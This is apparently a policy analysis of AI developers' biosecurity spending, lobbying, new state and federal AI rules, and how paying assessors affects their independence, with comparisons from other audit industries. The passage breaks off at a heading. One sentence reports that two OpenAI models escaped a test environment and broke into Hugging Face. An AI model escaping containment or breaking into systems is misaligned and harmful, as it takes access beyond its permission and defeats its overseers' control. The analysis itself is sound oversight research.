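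Better models will help most where thinking is the slow part of the work. CEPI could use one to choose a vaccine design sooner, but it would still have to test the vaccine on people and get it manufactured. SecureBio also could not use model credits to buy the consumables its sequencing laboratory needs.

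## Does biosecurity spending buy goodwill or lighter regulation?

Biosecurity spending may have earned OpenAI some goodwill, but there is little sign that it has led to lighter regulation. American states passed stricter laws for AI developers while the spending was growing, and OpenAI now supports several of them. The more serious worry is that politicians will treat money for vaccines and sewage monitoring as a substitute for restraint in building models. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, which was involved in most of the grants, investments and free access described so far.

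### Three separate suspicions

Someone who accuses a developer of buying goodwill could mean any of these:

- The spending improves the company's reputation, so officials, journalists and biosecurity experts treat it more kindly than its models deserve.
- The spending supports the argument that developers already do enough voluntarily and that governments don't need binding rules.
- The spending shifts attention from restraining models to strengthening society's defences, which costs a developer much less than delaying a product.

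All of these could be true of a company whose staff sincerely fear a pandemic, and most grants fit either motive. Behaviour is useful evidence when we would expect it under only one motive. A company that mainly wants a better reputation would announce large totals early and lose interest in dull projects. One that wants to avoid regulation would cite its voluntary work while opposing binding rules. One that wants to shift attention would support rules for other industries and resist any that could delay its own releases.

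The evidence on whether developers fund biosecurity for their reputation is mixed. OpenAI publicised Rosalind Biodefense before it had any results, and most of the developers' contribution to the UK lab is credits and access, announced as a headline figure. But the OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio pays for unglamorous work, sequencing sewage. The foundation has also been slow to publicise its biosecurity grants, so publicity was probably not its main aim.

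### What OpenAI asks of governments

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, a plan with five parts: giving trusted defenders access to its models, speeding up vaccines and drugs, building early warning systems, improving diagnosis and response, and measuring the results. OpenAI wants governments to identify the most important threats, pay for places to validate new tools, support manufacturing and modernise procurement. Modernising procurement would probably also make it easier for OpenAI to sell to governments. In the plan, OpenAI does not ask governments to require anything of AI developers.

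That fits the suspicion about shifting attention, but a plan for vaccines and early warning doesn't have to cover the regulation of chatbots, which OpenAI had addressed in a separate paper the same month. That paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), proposes a federal law that would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The law would also require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had enough staff and expertise.

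The details are more favorable to developers. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that shares the blueprint's title, points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. It adds that, with about five leading developers to assess, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

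OpenAI can reasonably answer that an underfunded agency shouldn't be able to hold up a model indefinitely. But a company trying to avoid restraint would want the same limits on CAISI, so this part of the blueprint is little evidence of motive. The blueprint's proposal to let CAISI give grants to assessment organisations is better evidence of good faith, because the grants would make those organisations less dependent on developers' money. A company that hoped to keep its assessors dependent would have no reason to propose this.

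OpenAI's stated reasons for funding defences are also good. It expects less responsible people to get hold of similar capabilities, and it notes that outbreaks can also be natural or accidental. Both points would hold even if OpenAI stopped releasing models. It also writes that its work should be judged by results, such as earlier warning and more effective countermeasures, rather than by the number of programmes it starts. Outsiders will be able to check those results in a few years.

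### How OpenAI's position on laws has changed

The best evidence for the suspicion that AI developers use voluntary action to avoid regulation comes from 2025, when OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, a California bill on the most severe risks from AI. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that August, OpenAI suggested that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or had a testing agreement with CAISI. OpenAI was therefore offering voluntary commitments in place of a state law, but biosecurity spending was not one of them.

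PYMNTS reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Commission to weaken some of the code's provisions before committing to it. OpenAI later described itself as the first American company to sign.

Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, and in 2026 OpenAI changed its position. In a policy agenda published on 3 June, OpenAI (2026) backed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In August it asked California to tighten SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. In September Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the situation called for more than voluntary commitments. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supported, and attributed the change to a recent jump in what models could do.

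A less flattering explanation for the August request is that OpenAI wanted to look responsible. A month earlier, two of its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thinks stricter rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. Kimura adds that the rules might still be necessary.

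The argument about competitors is weaker than it sounds, because SB 53 requires only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. Lehane also wants federal rules to cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories. A startup would be exempt from both, although a medium-sized rival might not be.

OpenAI's support for regulation is also better evidence of sincerity in some cases than in others. Lehane endorsed two California bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September, after the legislature had passed them. Newsom signed both the same day, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), so the endorsement can't have changed much, though it did put OpenAI at odds with the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that opposed the bills. Lehane's support for independent audits in Massachusetts is better evidence,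 because legislators there were still considering the requirement and it could have failed.

Lehane also endorsed AB 1864, which requires gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers. Newsom signed it on 30 September, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). An AI developer can easily support this law because the cost falls on another industry. But many people who work on biosecurity have long wanted mandatory screening, so the endorsement is equally consistent with sincere concern.

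OpenAI's record looks most self-interested on liability. In April 2026, it backed an Illinois bill that would have limited what developers owe after a disaster, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. In its blueprint two months later, OpenAI opposed any "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility. It may have changed its mind, or it may not have considered the Illinois limits a blanket exemption.

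### Do the new rules create demand for biological testing?

They create demand for auditors, but not necessarily for people who know about viruses.

| Rule | Date | Role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2025 | Independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | No outside test required |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | Similar to California after a 2026 amendment |
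| SB 315 (Illinois) | July 2026 | Annual independent audit |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | September 2026 | Official designation of assessors and a register of auditors |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary promise to hire an external auditor |

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required third-party audits of developers' risk assessments and safeguards, according to a California State Assembly analysis of later legislation. Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that AI helps someone create a biological weapon. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

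New York's law originally differed a good deal from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, *The new frontier*).

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

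However, an audit of safety practices is different from a test of a model. California's auditing laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could do this by reading documents and interviewing staff, without asking the model questions about virology. The work might suit an accounting firm better than SecureBio. Audits would create demand for biologists indirectly, if a developer promised outside biological tests in its safety framework and the auditor checked that they had happened.

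California also has until 1 January 2029 to set up its register, and nobody has to be on it to carry out a covered audit before then. Several generations of models will probably come out by that date.

The White House accord has a much closer deadline. To keep their promise, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then they are also supposed to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company should also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by that date. The accord, signed on 29 September, gave no dates, and the White House published them only on 3 December.

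Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if there are no standards to audit against yet.

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sees the accord as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation for big developers. So the view that voluntary action is enough prevails at the federal level for now. But the companies secured that outcome with promises about audits and internal controls, and there is no sign that biosecurity grants contributed. OpenAI had also called for mandatory national rules less than three weeks before the accord.

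### Did developers time their announcements?

OpenAI publishes policy papers when politicians are paying attention. Its federal blueprint came out on 2 June 2026, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Altman met congressional leaders that week and that two members of Congress were circulating a draft AI bill. The biodefence plan appeared the same month. The timing is not improper, because a policy proposal is most useful when someone is about to make policy.

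The timing of the funding matches political events less closely. OpenAI's investments in Valthos and Red Queen Bio became public in October and November 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53, so they were too late to help defeat it. The foundation's grant to SecureBio took so long to arrange that it would have been hard to time for a particular vote.

With so many bills, orders and accords in 2026, almost any announcement would fall within a few weeks of one. For instance, the British government announced the UK AI Biosecurity Lab 25 days after the White House accord, with no obvious connection between the two. The timing of a company's announcement would be stronger evidence if an internal document showed that the company had chosen the date for political reasons.

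Developers also have more direct ways to influence politicians. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to Tech Newsday, which cites the campaign group Issue One. That is more than all investors put into the Valthos and Red Queen Bio rounds combined. A company can both lobby and fund biosecurity, and its lobbyists may be better received if they can point to a well-known vaccine project.

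### NTI's praise for OpenAI

NTI's relationship with OpenAI shows how little the order of events can prove. About a year before NTI won its OpenAI grant, its website published *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* by Teran, an NTI consultant. Teran praised the protections on ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 system that could browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. Teran also commended OpenAI for treating the system as high-risk without waiting for definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card, and inviting government researchers and nonprofits to a biodefence summit.

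The dates don't show whether Teran's praise for the safeguards was connected to OpenAI's grant to NTI a year later. NTI may have been courting a future donor, or OpenAI may have been rewarding a friend. It is just as possible that Teran thought the safeguards were good and that OpenAI chose NTI because few organisations know as much about international biosecurity. Even if the grant had come first, the dates wouldn't have proved that OpenAI bought the praise.

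The post itself is more informative. It mostly repeats OpenAI's description of the safeguards, so it isn't independent evidence that they worked. But Teran also asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it would catch people with bad intentions. Those were the right questions, and someone who only wanted to flatter OpenAI could have left them out.

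The post also suggests that a developer can earn goodwill from biosecurity experts through its safeguards, without giving them money. An outsider could check whether the grant made a difference by comparing what NTI writes about OpenAI with what it writes about developers with similar protections, before and after August 2026.

### If defences improve, will companies relax their safeguards?

A developer that believes society can catch an outbreak early might worry less about the information its models provide. It could then release a model sooner or let it answer more questions, which would undo some of the benefit of better defences.

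How much of the benefit would disappear depends on how much safeguards weaken in response. Suppose better defences cut the expected damage from each attack by 20%. Weaker safeguards would then have to make attacks 25% more likely to return total expected harm to its old level. If the increase were smaller, expected harm would still be lower than before.

A defence that covers only some kinds of attack offsets a smaller increase in attacks. If early detection reduces damage by 20%, but only for attacks that make up half of the total risk, expected harm falls by 10%. Weaker safeguards could help attackers of every kind, and a rise of about 11% in the number of attacks would cancel that reduction.

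Kaufman, the head of SecureBio's Detection division, accepts that the effect is real but thinks it is small compared with the other pressures on developers to keep their safeguards, such as reputation, legal liability, the risk of government orders and their own moral concerns. He also points out that the work his grant funds would only flag attacks earlier and wouldn't come close to preventing all the harm, so no sensible company would treat it as a replacement for safeguards.

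He adds that if this side effect outweighed the benefits of defence, it would make sense to fund work that visibly increases the danger, such as hunting for new viruses, to frighten others into acting. He considers that a terrible idea. This is a good argument against refusing to build defences at all, but it doesn't settle whether developers should pay for them, because government-funded sewage monitoring would protect people just as well and give OpenAI less to take credit for.

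Kaufman's reassurance also depends on the legal and public pressure staying strong, and developers' spending could weaken it. OpenAI might point to the foundation's grant as proof that it is dealing with the danger, and politicians might then ask less of the company. Kaufman calls this political cover his largest concern about the grant. He says nobody should accept philanthropy as an excuse for recklessness, and he wants people to keep pressing OpenAI and its competitors to slow down. He thinks campaigning for good regulation matters even more, since no company gains by slowing down alone.

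OpenAI doesn't seem to have used its biosecurity spending this way in the policy papers and endorsements described above. It presents its defensive work as an addition to safeguards and testing. But the blueprint would let developers explain why any remaining risk is "appropriately managed" and would tailor safeguards to how a model is used. Under those terms, a company could one day argue that DNA screening and early detection make a less restricted model acceptable.

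If it did so in a system card, outsiders could check whether the defences were good enough to justify the change. A lobbyist could make the same argument to a legislator in private, and Kaufman would have no chance to object.

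## What has happened in other industries where the assessed pay the assessor?

In several other industries, assessors have given more favourable results when the companies they judged paid them. The size of the effect varies a lot. Pollution auditors in one Indian state made up readings, while an American credit rating agency seems to have raised its ratings by a fraction of a grade. The Indian evidence is the most hopeful, because many of the same auditors became much more truthful once the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them.

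### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The pollution regulator in Gujarat oversees about 20,000 plants, far more than it can inspect properly. Since 1996 a court order has required many of the dirtier ones to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200, which was less than the measurements cost, so some auditors presumably skipped the measurements.

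Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant got.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), nearly double the usual price and enough to cover the work.
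- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned more.

The researchers also rechecked some of the plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the researchers found that 59% did. Auditors had reported most plants as just under the limit, where a reading attracts little attention. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

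| | Auditors | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. That makes sense because the regulator seldom shut down a plant that was slightly over the limit, but usually threatened closure or cut off the power when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

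Duflo and colleagues can't say which part of the package worked, because every plant under the new rules got all of it. But some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the scheme, or from auditors being honest because they had more money.

Bonuses can't explain all of the increase either, since auditors were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, before the bonuses began. Reported pollution rose again when they did, by about 0.26 standard deviations, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't randomise who got bonuses. There is also tentative evidence that the rechecks mattered by themselves, as auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after a recheck at one of their plants.

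The parts probably depend on each other. Random assignment stops a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, but an auditor whose fee is guaranteed and whose work nobody checks could still skip the measurements or take a bribe.

Gujarat nevertheless adopted only some of the package. It introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, but 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the regulator still wasn't sending anyone to recheck readings on site. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, helped pay for the experiment. J-PAL's case study describes the reform as a success and doesn't mention the missing rechecks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well Gujarat's present system works. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but kept their old rules.

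This reform would be harder to copy in AI testing. A plant that refused an audit risked losing its water and electricity, whereas an AI developer decides whether to let an assessor see an unreleased model. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. Few organisations can test a model for biological dangers, so a random draw might have only two or three candidates.

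AI assessments are also harder to recheck. A second team can measure the same chimney a week or two later, and it could repeat SecureBio's knowledge tests if the developer supplied the same version of the model. But nobody can recheck in the same way whether refusals are "relatively robust". CAISI also assessed GPT-5.5, but it tested a version that refused fewer requests, so its results are not a direct check on SecureBio's.

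AI assessors also have less reason to cheat. Gujarat's auditors competed on price to write reports that the regulator hardly used, while SecureBio publishes under its own name, sells to rival developers and has grant income. AI assessors seem unlikely to invent data on the scale that Gujarat's auditors did. But the same Gujarat firms behaved differently under different rules, which is relevant to any assessor whose funding changes, as SecureBio's has.

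### Drug and device studies

There is much more evidence from medicine, where the influence is subtler. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would.

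The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They found too little research on side effects to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on the usual quality checks, such as whether researchers randomised patients properly, kept track of them and reported all the outcomes they had measured, except that sponsored studies were better at blinding.

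A study can pass all these checks and still favour the sponsor, for instance by comparing a new drug with a weak rival or measuring only the outcome the drug is most likely to improve. In the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, pointed to how questions are framed and how studies are designed.

A more innocent explanation is that companies may mostly pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will work. Nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random, so the review can't fully separate backing a good drug from designing an easy test. However, Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies, which backing better drugs wouldn't explain. The finding rests on only six papers, but it suggests that some of the influence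 comes in when people write up the results.

This evidence is most relevant to uplift studies such as Active Site's laboratory trial, because it suggests that a sponsor's influence can persist despite good blinding and complete reporting. The gap between results and conclusions also resembles the one between SecureBio's findings on GPT-5.5's safeguards and OpenAI's favourable retelling of them.

The comparison has limits. The review includes studies that companies ran themselves, which are closer to Anthropic's own trials than to SecureBio's reports. A drug company also nearly always wants its drug to succeed, whereas a developer has mixed feelings about a high virology score. If sponsorship has a similar effect in AI, it will probably be easier to find in claims about safeguards.

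### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and its competitor S&P did the same in July 1974. So for four years the two agencies graded the same bonds, with issuers paying Moody's and investors paying S&P.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. The ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to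 gain from a better rating.

A higher rating may still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. Bonsall attributes this to the confidential information an agency can access through its contract with the borrower, so some bonds may have been safer than outsiders realised.

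Both explanations could be partly right. Better information might well raise some ratings, but it is less clear why it would raise them only where the fees or the stakes were high. Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared two more recent agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

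In another study they cite, Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged a type of complex debt more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated it, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. This gives some support to firewalls like SecureBio's, since people with the same employer seem to have made better judgements when they were further from the business side.

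Bonsall's defence of issuer payment is weaker for AI, because an assessor can get confidential access without taking a fee from the developer, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The small size of the S&P effect is more worrying, because nobody could have spotted a bias of a fifth of a rating category in a single rating. To detect it, Jiang and colleagues needed several years of bonds and a second agency that had rated the same ones. SecureBio has published only a few assessments of OpenAI's models, and a second assessor seldom runs the same biological tests on the same version, so a bias of that size could persist for years before anyone had enough data to detect it.

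### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after using outside partnerships to hide its debts. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved its accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

Andersen's staff discussed the risks of keeping Enron as a client at a meeting in February 2001, according to documents that investigators from the House of Representatives obtained (Fox News, 2015). An Andersen accountant wrote that the discussion focused on the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, who was also earning money from one of the partnerships. Andersen estimated that its fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, decided that it could manage the risks and kept the client.

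Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later dismissed the idea that fees had made the firm less vigilant, according to the finance publication CFO. This view has some merit, since Enron's fees in 2000 were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But the Houston staff who worked on Enron depended on those fees far more than the firm as a whole did. Similarly, a team at a nonprofit can depend on a developer's money for its jobs even if that money is a modest share of the nonprofit's income.

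Enron is much weaker evidence than the studies above, because it is a single case with nothing to compare it to, and Andersen might have made the same mistakes for a smaller fee. The February meeting is still informative, because people who knew about a serious problem also knew what the client was worth and were confident they could handle it. SecureBio's AI staff were similarly confident about the foundation's grant, though nothing they have done resembles approving false accounts.

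SecureBio does both assessments and data filtering work, much as Andersen did both auditing and consulting. After Enron, Congress restricted the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit, and created a body to oversee and discipline auditors. A similar restriction in AI might force SecureBio to choose between assessment and data filtering for each developer.

Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, wanted a rule that companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't include one in the law. Companies also continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

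### Carmakers and the Health Effects Institute

Industry money has sometimes paid for sound research with unwelcome results. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry founded the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study air pollution, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The EPA provides half of the institute's core funding. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists Ford, General Motors, Toyota and about 20 other vehicle and engine companies among its funders.

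The institute's best-known test came in the late 1990s. Two large studies, one of six American cities and the other using American Cancer Society data, had linked air pollution to earlier deaths. The EPA relied on them when it tightened its limits on fine particles, and industry groups disputed the findings. The EPA, Congress and industry then asked the institute to check the studies.

According to the Health Effects Institute, a team led by Daniel Krewski audited a sample of the original data and recalculated the results. The team then tested whether the findings held up under other statistical models. The EPA says the team confirmed the quality of the data and reproduced the original results. The institute later supported a longer follow-up of the people in the cancer society study.

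Carmakers kept funding the institute, and it has kept publishing findings that support regulating them. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a study which found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns. The institute also calls itself impartial in the report, but the Krewski reanalysis is much better evidence of that.

The joint funding probably helped, because the EPA and the carmakers often want different answers, and a result that too obviously pleased one would have annoyed the other. One committee also oversees the research and a separate one reviews it. But people cite this institute because it succeeded, and a single success doesn't show how often joint funding works.

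The AI Safety Fund is the closest equivalent in AI, but no government contributes to it, and the developers' association runs it. A version with public money would also depend on politicians, who could cut its budget as quickly as they cut pandemic grants in 2025.

Research on air pollution is also easier to keep independent than a pre-release assessment. Researchers can measure a city's air without a carmaker's permission, and a finding about exhaust fumes affects all carmakers at once. The institute is therefore a better precedent for jointly funded benchmarks and laboratory trials than for testing one company's unreleased model.

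### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of funding on AI evaluations the way Jiang and colleagues did for bonds. The best-known dispute about such funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI wrote with more than 60 mathematicians and introduced in November 2024. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%.

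Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the test. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known this, and some later said they might not have taken part if they had. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time of o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

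There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that promise or that its money affected the problems. But when OpenAI announced the score, outsiders could not independently check it. Epoch later set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. SecureBio takes a similar precaution by keeping some of its tasks entirely to itself.

In April 2025 Epoch tested OpenAI's public release of o3, which scored about 10%. This doesn't show that the first score was dishonest, because the released model was different, OpenAI had probably let the earlier one use more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. Epoch could run its own test without special access from OpenAI, but an assessor who needs a version without safeguards has to ask the developer for it.

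## Which payment arrangements keep an assessor independent?

No payment arrangement keeps an assessor completely independent. Independence also depends on who chooses the assessor, who sets its fee, who controls access to the model and who may publish the results. Changing who pays usually affects only the choice of assessor and the fee.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who sets the fee | Who controls access | Who may publish |
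|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment, disclosed | Developer | Both negotiate | Developer | Depends on the contract |
| Refusing payment | Both must agree | No fee | Developer | Depends on the access agreement |
| Cap on one client's share | Developer | Both negotiate, up to the cap | Developer | Depends on the contract |
| Rotation | Developer, but not the same one for long | Both negotiate | Developer | Depends on the contract |
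| Pooled fund that selects and pays | Fund | Fund | Developer | Fund's rules and the access agreement |
| Compulsory levy | Public body or fund | Public body or fund | Developer, unless the law requires access | Whatever the law provides |
| Government contract | Agency | Agency, usually by tender | Developer, unless the law requires access | Mostly the agency |

### Direct payment with disclosure

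Companies have long paid their auditors directly. *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), from the international ethics board for accountants (IESBA), accepts it as normal for a company to negotiate and pay its own auditor's fee, but warns that this gives the auditor a financial reason to please the company and may let the company intimidate the auditor.

Readers learn from a disclosure that the problem exists, but not how much to discount the findings. A statement that OpenAI covered the costs of an assessment is more useful if it also gives the share of the assessor's income that comes from OpenAI. Even with full disclosure, the developer still chooses the assessor and controls access.

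### Refusing payment

METR, which takes no money from AI companies, has tightened its rules on donations from their employees. Elizabeth Barnes of METR once wrote that METR was open to such gifts if they made up less than half of its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The words "at the direction of" matter because many people give through donor-advised funds, where donors no longer own the shares they put in but still recommend which charities get the money.

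Refusing money has a cost. Barnes said that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree, especially with AI companies' pay rising so fast.

It also makes the assessor depend on donors, who may have a stake in a developer themselves. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation programme, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), and the company adds three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee pledges. If such an employee pledges $100,000 in shares, charities should eventually get $400,000 at today's share price, but less if the price falls. An assessor that relied on these gifts would owe Anthropic nothing, but it could reduce its own income by publishing a report that frightened investors.

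METR's rule excludes this money only while the giver works for a developer, and it doesn't mention investors or former employees. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants to it, and that fund's main donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. There is no sign that this has affected METR's work. A ban on every donor with a stake in AI would be hard to apply, since almost any large endowment owns some Google or Microsoft shares.

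An assessor that refuses fees may still not fully control what it publishes. METR had unusually good access for its first Frontier Risk Report, testing internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and seeing the models' written reasoning. But it first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in the public report.

### A cap on one client's share of income

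Financial auditors have rules for clients that supply a large share of their income. If a listed company or similar client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) requires the firm to consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues the second year's opinion. The firm must arrange the review if that would reduce the threat to its independence to an acceptable level. After five such years, the firm must give up the audit. For other clients, the threshold is 30% for five years, and exceeding it can lead to an outside review but doesn't require the firm to give up the audit. The British accountancy body ICAEW lists the 15% threshold among the changes to its code.

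The firm may, however, stay on after five years if a regulator or professional body agrees that this is in the public interest, for example because no other firm could do the job. So few organisations can test models for biological dangers that AI assessors could use this exception all the time.

The threshold is meant to prevent situations like the following hypothetical one. Suppose an assessor receives and spends $6 million a year and has 30 employees, each costing $200,000 a year including overheads. One developer provides a fifth of the assessor's income, or $1.2 million, and stops funding it after a harsh report.

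Without reserves, the assessor is short $100,000 a month. If layoffs take three months, it will have overspent by $300,000 before they take effect. To balance its budget for the year, it then has to save $1.2 million in the remaining nine months, which means laying off eight people rather than six.

With $3 million in reserves, or six months' spending, the same assessor could keep all its staff for two and a half years while it looked for other clients. The director could approve the harsh report without worrying about laying off eight people. But an assessor that saved 5% of its income each year would need ten years to save that much, and one that charges only enough to cover its costs would have to get the money from a donor.

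Restricted grants from other funders make an assessor more dependent on a developer's money. If the developer supplies 20% of the assessor's income, and half of the total can be spent only on other projects, the developer supplies 40% of the money that managers are free to use.

This client supplies 20% of the assessor's income, which is over the 15% threshold. The assessor could cut the developer's fees to about $850,000, or keep them and raise $2 million from other sources. Either would make it less dependent on that client. But six developers could each supply 15%, and the assessor would then get 90% of its income from the industry it assesses without breaking the rule.

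A cap would also need a rule for connected donors. If SecureBio had to count the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI as one client, it would need a total income of about $115 million to keep the foundation's $17.2 million grant alone within 15%. It took in $7.3 million in 2024. SecureBio could argue that the foundation is a separate body and that the grant pays for detection, not assessments. But IESBA's threshold covers all the fees a client pays, including those for other services, because an auditor can fear losing any of them. IESBA also tells firms to look at how much a single office or partner depends on a client, which can be a lot even when the client provides a small share of the whole organisation's income.

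### Rotation

Rotation limits how long an assessor may work for the same developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recommends it and compares it to the obligations of companies listed in the United Kingdom. An assessor in its last year with a developer has no renewal to protect, at least until it becomes eligible again.

However, rotation conflicts with Adan and colleagues' condition that an assessor can keep testing a developer's successive models. A fixed end date would be compatible with that condition if the developer couldn't end the arrangement earlier. But rotation would still replace the assessor just as its knowledge of the older models became useful. SecureBio could compare GPT-5.5's behaviour with GPT-5.4's because it had tested both, whereas a new assessor would have had only the published reports.

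One solution would be to have two assessors test each model and let the developer replace only one at a time. Two audit firms sometimes share an audit in a similar way, and if only one of them depends heavily on the client, IESBA lets the other firm's involvement count as the outside review. This arrangement would cost more and occupy two specialist teams with work that one could do.

### The proposed assessment fund

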